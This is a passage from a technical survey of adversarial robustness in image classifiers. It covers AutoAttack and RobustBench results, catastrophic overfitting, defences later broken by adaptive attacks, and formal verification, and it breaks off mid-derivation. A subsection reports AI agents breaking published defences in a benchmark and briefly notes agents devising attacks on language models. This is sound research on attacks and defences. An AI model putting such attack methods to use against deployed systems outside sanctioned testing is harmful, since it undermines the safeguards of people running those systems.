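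Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits its popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a varied set of attacks. There are four:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss is a form of PGD that chooses its own step size, starting large and taking smaller steps when progress stalls.
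- A second Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong classes. Its loss divides the gap between the correct and the target score by another gap between high scores, so multiplying all scores by ten has no effect on it.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class, treating the boundary between the classes as flat at each step.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the class scores, so it can work where gradients are useless.

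AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. In an early large-scale test, it gave lower accuracies than the original papers had reported for almost every network. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to every entry at the same radius and on the same test images, so its scores are directly comparable. Its rules exclude some designs that make attacks fail without making the network more robust, such as networks whose gradients are zero. Designers can still tune a defence to a fixed test, so the organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one particular defence, and list the lowest known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure.

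### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows some RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These networks date from 2020 or earlier and score well below today's best, but they show how the methods perform without large amounts of extra data. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network with 34 layers, ten times as wide as the basic design. ResNet-18 is much smaller, with 18 layers.

| Training | Network | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
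|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian trained to resemble an image | WRN-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Curvature penalty | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| PGD adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Local-linearity penalty | WRN-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD adversarial training, stopped early | WRN-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |

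AutoAttack made the standard network misclassify every image it had previously classified correctly. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 44.04%, a difference far too large to come from a slightly weaker attack.

TRADES scored nine points higher than plain adversarial training on the same architecture, but the loss function may explain only part of that lead. If adversarial training runs too long, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Rice and colleagues, who described this robust overfitting in 2020, stopped training early and reached 53.42% with plain PGD training, although on a wider network. Averaging the weights during training also helps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduces benchmark results for ResNet-18 in which averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy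 of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49%.

The penalties did worse overall. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that curvature penalties achieve robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. That now seems overstated, since the curvature penalty's 38.50% is about six points below PGD training on a ResNet-18 in Pan's figures. The local-linearity penalty came close to TRADES, but it also runs an attack during training. The Jacobian entry does not test the plain penalty, because its method trains the Jacobian to look like a natural image rather than to be small. RobustBench has no entry that relies only on a plain input-gradient or Jacobian penalty.

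### The cost in standard accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the RobustBench networks with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the standard accuracy of the robust networks was on average 7.6 points lower. The average gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 8.5 points at 4/255. When Bunzel compared only networks with identical architectures, the CIFAR-100 gap shrank to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 gap hardly changed.

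These averages give only a rough idea of how much clean accuracy robust networks lose, because they include many old networks and the reference figures come from other people's training runs. For example, Bunzel uses 96.0% for a standard WRN-28-10, while RobustBench's own standard WRN-28-10 has 94.78%. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, so the loss has shrunk but not disappeared.

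Part of the loss in standard accuracy depends on β, the weight of the penalty. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used TRADES to train a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Raising β from 2 to 6 reduced standard accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest, at 71.31%, with β = 3 and lowest, at 70.69%, with β = 6. A heavier penalty can therefore reduce standard accuracy without improving robustness.

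### Model size, extra data and the best results

Larger networks are more accurate under attack when trained on the same data. Gowal and colleagues trained three networks on 100 million generated images in 2021, and RobustBench lists AutoAttack accuracies of 58.63% for a ResNet-18, 63.44% for a WRN-28-10 and 66.11% for a WRN-70-16.

Data matter at least as much. A WRN-70-16 from 2020 scored 57.20% without extra data and 65.88% with extra real photographs. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with the same architecture and 50 million images generated by a better diffusion model. Gowal's network of the same size scored 4.6 points lower with twice as many generated images, so the quality of the images seems to matter as well as their number.

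Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data for one vision transformer. When trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, it had a standard accuracy of 77.16% and an accuracy of 56.85% under PGD-40. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Much of the loss of accuracy that seems unavoidable when training for robustness can therefore be due to a shortage of training data, at least for this kind of network.

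As of late 2026, the highest published AutoAttack accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be 74.97%, excluding results that a stronger attack has since lowered. Wu and colleagues obtained it, with a standard accuracy of 95.76%, by training a larger transformer for 10,000 passes through the data. The same design had reached only 72.17% after 2,000 passes. RobustBench does not list this network. The top entry there is a WRN-94-16 with 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026. MeanSparse scored higher than either network under AutoAttack, with 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%.

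On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues reached 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for RobustBench's leader. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that CIFAR-10 scores may level off near 90% even with further growth, partly because some permitted changes produce images that people also misclassify.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The simplest way to make adversarial training cheaper is to take one large step instead of ten small ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the image

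x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)),

in which every pixel value with a nonzero gradient has moved as far as the radius allows. Training on such images often works for a while and then fails abruptly. The network still classifies FGSM images correctly, but multi-step attacks break it almost every time. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

A classifier trained with FGSM can have a low training loss and still be vulnerable, because FGSM tests only one extreme point of the permitted set. If the loss rises on the way to that point and falls again before reaching it, training misses the harmful images in between. In one of Pan's runs, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data.

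Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights more often. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD changes pointed in similar directions before the collapse and in unrelated directions after it. A weak multi-step attack, PGD with three steps of 2/255, was also misleading, as accuracy under it rose to 86% when the network collapsed. Three such steps cannot reach the edge of the permitted set from the original image.

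The training loss gave almost no sign of the collapse. Pan moved the weights gradually from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The loss changed by no more than 7.5% throughout, but accuracy under PGD-10 lost about 70% of its value. As a remedy, Pan checks PGD-10 accuracy on separate images after each pass through the training data and returns to the averaged weights if it drops by more than eight points. Combined with an improved one-step method, this gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10, with no collapse in four runs. Without the resets, two of four runs collapsed. Pan calculates that seeing no collapse in four runs is still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

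Other remedies make the loss closer to linear, so that one step better approximates the worst case. GradAlign penalises the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby image. ELLE takes two random images from the permitted set and a mixture of them, and penalises the difference between the loss at the mixture and the same mixture of the other two losses. N-FGSM adds random noise before the step, which takes no extra computation, but it still collapses at large radii. Vision transformers seem less prone to the problem, according to *SORA* (2026).

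De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether methods from certified training can prevent the collapse of FGSM training. One method, Exp-IBP, multiplies the loss under attack, raised to the power 1 − α, by the IBP loss, raised to the power α. Another, ForwAbs, adds a penalty on an upper bound for the width of the IBP intervals at the output. Narrow intervals limit how much the loss can vary within the permitted set. Both methods prevented the collapse in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 and 24/255.

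The table gives AutoAttack accuracies for a seven-layer network after longer training, averaged over five runs. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs used N-FGSM as their attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
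| IBP only | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

At the larger radii, both additions prevented most of the damage. IBP alone, which uses no attack in training, beat PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. But the accuracies there are very low. A classifier that gives every image the same label is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack, so 16.73% is a modest result. On CIFAR-100, PGD training remained clearly better. The methods also have to suit the network and data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM never collapsed on its own, but adding another IBP-based loss made it collapse at 12/255.

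### How far to trust the rankings

A large difference in accuracy between two networks under the same strong attacks is evidence that one is more resistant, but a high score does not rule out failures that the attacks missed. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high on the validation images even though robustness on the test images was gone. AutoAttack combines four attacks, but three of them follow gradients and may fail for the same reason, so combining them helps less than their number suggests.

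Pan also found that networks trained with different methods tend to withstand AutoAttack on the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, though collapsed networks don't follow this pattern. Pan takes the agreement as a sign of real robustness. It rules out some accidents of a single network as the cause, but it could also arise if AutoAttack regularly missed harmful changes on the same images.

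RobustBench's own corrections are more reassuring for plain adversarial training. Stronger attacks have lowered accuracy below the AutoAttack score for 16 of the 99 networks on its CIFAR-10 list. Eleven of these are adversarially trained networks of ordinary design, and they lost at most 0.13 points. The other five lost between 0.37 and 11.1 points, and each has an unusual component, such as a special activation function or a second network. These corrections support the practitioners' view that AutoAttack ranks ordinary adversarially trained networks consistently, although nobody has published a stronger attack for most of the list.

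A direct comparison also supports practitioners. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack to compare adversarial training with several kinds of certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training beat the best certified method by up to 25 points in standard accuracy and up to 15 points under attack. On MNIST at 0.1, the best certified method did better under attack. De Bartolomeis and colleagues warn that AutoAttack may substantially understate the true error, so adversarial training's lead under attack might not carry over in full to true robust accuracy. This does not affect its lead in standard accuracy, which is measured without an attack.

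The other practical argument for adversarial training is that it scales to larger datasets. De Bartolomeis and colleagues left ImageNet out of their comparison because certified training with relaxations does not scale to it. When Bunzel surveyed RobustBench, it listed 30 robust ImageNet networks, with an average AutoAttack accuracy of 46.69% for perturbations of size 4/255.

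## Case reports: defences that passed their tests and then failed

A defence is a training method or added component intended to make a classifier robust. Researchers have often published defences with high accuracy under attack, which better attacks later reduced, sometimes to zero. The usual cause is gradient masking, where harmful changes to the image still exist but the gradient does not lead an attack towards them.

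### A hidden dip

Suppose that a network has one input x, which an attacker may set anywhere between −1 and 1, and that its margin is

m(x) = 0.5 − 10·(ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7) + ReLU(x − 0.8)).

Up to x = 0.6, all three neurons are off and the margin is 0.5. The margin then falls to −0.5 at x = 0.7 and climbs back to 0.5 at x = 0.8, where it stays because the three terms cancel. The network is wrong between 0.65 and 0.75, which is 5% of the permitted range.

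If PGD starts from the unaltered input, say x = 0, it never moves, because the gradient there is zero. A random start helps only if it lands between 0.6 and 0.8, which happens 10% of the time. From there PGD reaches the dip, provided its steps are too small to jump across it. Twenty random starts all miss with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, and the input then passes as robust. More starts would soon solve the problem in one dimension, but images have thousands of pixel values. If ten of them had to lie in such a band at once, a random start would succeed about once in ten billion tries.

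A complete verifier finds the dip every time. The neurons switch on at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which splits the range into four pieces. The margin is linear on each piece, so its lowest value must be at the end of one. Checking the pieces shows that it is at x = 0.7.

Very large class scores can have the same effect. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with class scores so large that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every pixel value. Auto-PGD with that loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. The network's designers had reported 43.17%, close to the AutoAttack result, but anyone who relied on the cross-entropy loss would have overestimated the network's robustness by almost 40 points.

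### Obfuscated gradients in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust, without proof, against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

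Some of these defences contain an operation that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a list of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the list unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Other defences alter the image at random on every run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. PixelDefend cleans the image with a generative model before classification, which takes so many consecutive computations that the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large.

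The table compares the original figures with those that Athalye and colleagues measured. The limit was 0.031 per pixel value, or about 8/255, except for the input transformations, where it applied to the root-mean-square change.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy | Why the first test was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | No useful gradient |
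| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | No useful gradient |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | No useful gradient, and partly random |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% | Attack fitted to a few fixed random patterns |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Gradient lost in a very long computation |

Two defences held up against the new attacks. Plain adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it, which had claimed only 16% at half the perturbation radius, kept 15%. Adding thermometer encoding to plain adversarial training made the network less robust, because the attack used in training was weak and the network did not learn to resist a stronger one.

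Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- An attack without access to the network's weights does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not increase the attack's success.

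The published results for thermometer encoding already included a sign that the direct attack was too weak. Altered images made for a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%.

Many researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that gradients were not masked. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a mistake because the signs don't cover every case. The hidden dip is one case they can fail to cover. Random sampling would quickly find it in one dimension, but 100,000 samples would almost certainly miss the version that requires ten pixels to have the right values at once.

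### Adaptive attacks

In 2017 hardly any papers on defences included an adaptive attack, which targets the specific defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they took from three leading conferences. Most were no more robust than a baseline network without the defence. All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

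The original tests had failed for ordinary reasons. Some left out part of the defence, such as a step that processes the image before classification. Others reused an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. In several cases the attack's loss was a poor measure of success, so even the image with the highest loss could have been one that the network classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

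One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many neurons on or off and make the loss jump. The reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%, but Croce and Hein measured 18.50% with AutoAttack. Of AutoAttack's four component attacks, FAB found no harmful changes, while Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44% on its own.

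### Cases since 2024

SABRE, a defence that processes the image before classification, appeared in 2024 at a leading computer-security conference with a claimed accuracy of about 89% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced this to 0% by correcting one line of the test code, which had replaced a usable gradient with a much worse one. The designers revised the defence three times. On CIFAR-10, the first two revisions also fell to 0% and the third to 4%, below random guessing. Two of the revisions rounded the pixel values, which left the gradient at zero or pointing the wrong way.

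Reviewers could have spotted the problem without running any code. The SABRE paper reported about 93% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey. On a set of speech recordings, it reported higher accuracy under PGD (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%).

The defence in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them at several layers of one network and combines the results. Under an attack with no size limit, the altered images came to resemble the target class, which the paper presented as a side effect of robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the official code and first reproduced its high AutoAttack scores. Their adaptive attacks then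 reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that human-readable changes are weak evidence of robustness. The random noise and the rule for combining results had made the loss so jagged that ordinary gradient steps got stuck.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial change within the allowed size. An adequate attack should find these changes, but this one found them for only 60% of the images. Running this test before publication would have revealed the weakness.

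The first version of the re-evaluation had a serious error of its own. It attacked in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's result, so the total could exceed the limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the permitted radius. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version, which uses a separate program to check the saved images. They are based on only 100 images per dataset, which is enough to establish a fall of 50 points but not the exact accuracy. The 11% on CIFAR-10 is about what guessing achieves, but the 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% expected from guessing, so some robustness may remain there.

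Some designers now report attacks that defeat their own defences. *ATAC* (2025) describes a correction applied to images at test time for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. With the correction, CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 86.27% under ordinary PGD and 5.83% under an attack the designers tailored to this defence.

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, which is meant to remove the attacker's change too. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack overrates such defences because the gradients vanish or explode, computing them takes a lot of memory, and the process is random. In *TARO* (2026), two purification defences fell to 0.0% under the newer DiffBreak attack. But DiffBreak limits how different the picture looks, not how far each pixel value moves, so this result does not refute claims of robustness to pixel changes of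 up to 8/255.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports the highest recent result, which outsiders have not yet tested: 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised network without adversarial training. No adversarially trained network has achieved as much. The test used AutoAttack's version for randomised networks, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. Since *Ensemble everything everywhere* also did well under AutoAttack, the figure should count as provisional until somebody tries a serious adaptive attack.

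### Attacks by AI agents

Re-evaluating a defence takes expert time, which is one reason it often happens late or never. Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but AI agents have since begun to do part of the work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code, a radius and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered within that radius. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half of its standard accuracy. In the final version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the simplified ones. The agents in their strongest combination together broke 37% and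 87%.

Old and messy research code caused much of the difficulty. In the first version of the study, the best agent got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a software library. Masked gradients were the other obstacle, and the agent never found a remedy when a gradient existed but gave no useful direction.

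These percentages do not measure how many defences are weak. Carlini and colleagues sometimes tested simplified versions of the defences or used poor settings, and they warn against treating a successful attack as proof that a defence is broken. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, since the agents often could not run the code. The results also date from 2025, and newer models are considerably more capable. There is little direct follow-up on image classifiers, and *ARMOR* (2026) still described teams of AI agents as largely unexplored in this field. For language models, *Claudini* reports that agents have devised attack algorithms that beat earlier methods.

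### How typical the failures are

The published failures are not a random sample. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, but their search found 211 distinct defences with public code. They also note that researchers rarely consider breaking one defence a contribution, so papers tend to cover several that share a flaw. This favours defences that look suspicious, and failed attempts to break a defence are less likely to be published.

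Selection cannot fully explain these failures, though. Athalye and colleagues tested every eligible defence from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to cover different ideas, and reported all their results.

The broadest comparison is Croce and Hein's test of 49 networks without random components. Accuracy under AutoAttack was more than ten points below the published figure for 13 networks and more than thirty points below it for eight of them. One MNIST network's accuracy fell from 64.25% to 0%, but the median drop was about four points. This sample is biased in the other direction because some designers did not supply their networks. The table shows selected results for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, including ME-Net, a randomised defence that Croce and Hein tested separately.

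| Training or defence | Reported accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-linearity penalty | 52.81% | 52.84% | none |
| Curvature penalty | 41.4% | 38.50% | 2.9 |
| PGD adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.4 |
| Jacobian trained to resemble an image | 15.5% | 0.26% | 15.2 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |
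| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.9 |

RobustBench's later corrections for adversarially trained networks were small. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), a stronger combination of attacks lowered one such network's measured robust accuracy only from 59.53% to 59.38%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, in contrast to the long series of broken defences. However, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES, which adds a penalty to the training loss, sometimes masks gradients, so some training runs produce networks that look more robust than they are.

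Accuracy measured under attack can overstate a defence's robustness by a few percentage points or by almost the entire reported value, depending on the defence. The errors found so far for plain adversarial training are small. But better attacks found all of them, so these figures would not reflect a small region of adversarial examples that both gradients and random starts miss.

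## Verifying standard and adversarially trained networks

A complete verifier can show how many harmful changes an attack has missed, if it finishes, whereas the attack itself cannot. Researchers have therefore run verifiers on networks trained without verification in mind, which Dathathri and colleagues call "verification-agnostic". The proofs nearly determine the true robust accuracy of a few small networks, but they still leave many images undecided for larger ones.

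### Exact search on small networks

Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the complete verifier Reluplex to find the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. Each query determines whether such a change exists within a given radius, so finding the smallest one takes a binary search. If a harmful change exists within 0.2 and provably none exists within 0.1, the next query tests 0.15. On an MNIST network, adversarial training increased the smallest harmful change by a factor of 4.2. Because this result is based on proofs, a better attack cannot overturn it. But Reluplex was so slow that the comparison covered only one tiny network and a small number of images.

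Mixed-integer programming extended exact search to larger networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each unstable neuron a switch a, which must be either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u and its output is y, the conditions are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The constraints describe the ReLU exactly, because they force y to equal z when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. If the switch a could take any value between 0 and 1, y could rise as far as u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. A standard solver starts from that relaxation and then fixes the switches one by one, as in branch and bound.

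Since stable neurons need no switch, Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLU neurons. They were also the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST network at radius 0.1. The solver found a misclassified image within the radius for 4.38% of the test images and proved the network robust on all the others. However, that network came from certified training, which makes such proofs easier.

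### One architecture under three kinds of training

Salman and colleagues used Tjeng's program to compare three ways of training the same architecture, MLP-B, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained it on unaltered MNIST images, on images altered by PGD, and on bounds from a relaxation. Adversarial and bound-based training used the same radius as testing.

They then tested each network with a PGD attack, with exact search limited to one hour, and with the triangle relaxation using the tightest possible range for every neuron. This relaxation gives the best bound possible under the convex relaxation barrier. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time.

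The table lists accuracies, converted from the error rates in the paper. The "upper bound" column gives the share of images for which exact search also found no harmful change.

| Training | Radius | Standard accuracy | PGD accuracy | Upper bound from exact search | Verified by exact search | Verified by triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 97.95% | 89.94% | 89.84% | 86.52% | 73.59% |
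| Standard | 0.03 | 97.95% | 79.63% | 79.57% | 51.33% | 34.30% |
| Standard | 0.05 | 97.95% | 46.63% | 46.63% | 5.96% | 2.05% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 98.47% | 95.83% | 95.82% | 94.22% | 89.96% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 98.38% | 93.94% | 93.89% | 88.62% | 76.71% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.67% | 84.14% | 83.75% | 65.63% | 38.41% |
| Relaxation bounds | 0.1 | 95.91% | 86.61% | 85.55% | 85.55% | 82.76% |
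| Relaxation bounds | 0.2 | 84.28% | 66.15% | 63.67% | 63.67% | 62.50% |
| Relaxation bounds | 0.3 | 60.78% | 42.71% | 40.15% | 40.15% | 39.83% |

At radius 0.05, the standard network's true robust accuracy is at most 46.63%, and the adversarially trained network's is at least 88.62%. These ranges do not overlap, so the adversarially trained network is more robust, whatever attacks may appear later. The same holds at 0.03, and adversarial training did not reduce standard accuracy at either of these small radii.

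The adversarially trained network is much harder to verify at 0.1, where the solver left about 18% of the images undecided after an hour. Its robust error therefore lies between 16.25% and 34.37%. The triangle relaxation alone gives an upper bound of 61.59%.

The solver decided every image for the network trained on relaxation bounds, so its robust error is exactly 14.45%, which gives a robust accuracy of 85.55%. This is at least 1.8 points higher than the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, while its standard accuracy is 0.76 points lower. The paper has only one network for each setting, so another training run might reverse this small lead. At larger radii, training on bounds lowers this architecture's standard accuracy much more, to only 60.78% at a radius of 0.3.

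Exact search also found harmful changes that PGD missed. At radius 0.1, it found them for 39 more of the 10,000 test images on the adversarially trained MLP-B, and for 106 more on the version trained on bounds. The difference was larger for MLP-A, which has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and was adversarially trained at the same radius. PGD gave an error of 11.51%, but exact search found at least 14.36%, or about 285 more images. The solver could prove only that the error was at most 30.81%, so PGD may have missed even more.

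Dathathri and colleagues later used a semidefinite relaxation to prove the adversarially trained MLP-B robust on 79.2% of 500 test images at radius 0.1, where its accuracy under PGD attack was 84.0%. Their table lists 34.4% for exact search, but this appears to be Salman's error bound copied as an accuracy, and the correct figure is 65.63%. With the corrected figure, the semidefinite method reduced the gap between verified and PGD accuracy from about 18 points to about five. On the standard network at radius 0.05, it raised verified accuracy from about 6% to 28.0%, compared with a PGD accuracy of 46.6%.

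### How the critical radius varies between images

Each image has a critical radius, the largest at which the network is still robust on it. The true robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of images whose critical radius is at least ε, so a benchmark with one fixed radius gives a single point on the curve of robust accuracy against radius.

The standard MLP-B is robust on more than half of the test images at a radius of 0.03, and on less than half at 0.05. Its median critical radius therefore lies between these two values, if misclassified images are counted as having a critical radius of zero.

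Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn (2023) measured such curves with verifiers in *A Preliminary Study of Critical Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For nearly all of a dozen MNIST networks commonly used in verification research, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. If the median is 0.04 and 16% of the images have a critical radius above twice the median (0.08), for example, a log-normal distribution implies that another 16% are below half the median (0.02) and about 2% are above four times the median (0.16).

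Two networks can therefore have the same robust accuracy at one radius and differ greatly at another. A network with a higher median and a wider spread than another may do better at a large radius but worse at a small one. The evidence for the log-normal shape comes from small networks on easy images, because finding a critical radius takes several complete verification runs for each image.

With an incomplete verifier, researchers can only bracket the critical radius between the largest radius at which a proof succeeds and the smallest at which an attack does. Salman and colleagues did this for ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was typically 1.5 to 5 times the largest proved radius for standard and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on bounds. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and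 2 for all the networks. Ten images are too few for a precise estimate, but the ratio shows how much a relaxation can understate the safe radius of a single image.

### Convolutional networks since 2020

Dathathri and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, which are closer to those people use for photographs. CNN-A has about 200,000 weights and 10,000 neurons, and CNN-B has about two million weights and 20,000 neurons. Later papers tested the same trained networks, so the results show how verifiers have improved.

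CNN-B-Adv is a CNN-B network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, with a standard accuracy of 80.3%. Under a PGD attack with perturbations of up to 2/255, it still classified 64.0% of 500 test images correctly. Linear programming proved robustness for only 2.2% of the images, and the semidefinite method for 32.8%. The semidefinite solver could take up to three hours per problem on a graphics processor, though most problems took less. A general-purpose semidefinite solver would have been infeasible because it would need roughly ten petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons.

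The jump from 2.2% to 32.8% exaggerates the advantage of semidefinite programming. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that plain CROWN proved 21.5% of 200 images robust on the same network. CROWN can never beat linear programming that uses the same neuron ranges, so the 2.2% is presumably due more to loose ranges than to the limits of linear methods.

Wang and colleagues' own method, β-CROWN, brought the larger improvement. It incorporates the splits from branch and bound into linear bound propagation. Ordinary CROWN can treat a split neuron as on or off, but it still minimises its bound on the margin over the whole permitted set, including images that the split has excluded. In a subproblem where a neuron's input z must be at least 0, β-CROWN subtracts βz from the linear bound on the margin, for some β ≥ 0. The bound remains valid because this lowers it where z is positive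 and raises it only where z is negative, on images that belong to another subproblem.

The pair of cancelling neurons, with margin 0.25 + c·ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, shows the effect. Suppose that the verifier has fixed the first neuron as on, so that x ≥ 0, but still uses the original upper line for the second. The linear bound on the margin is then

0.25 − c/2 + cx/2.

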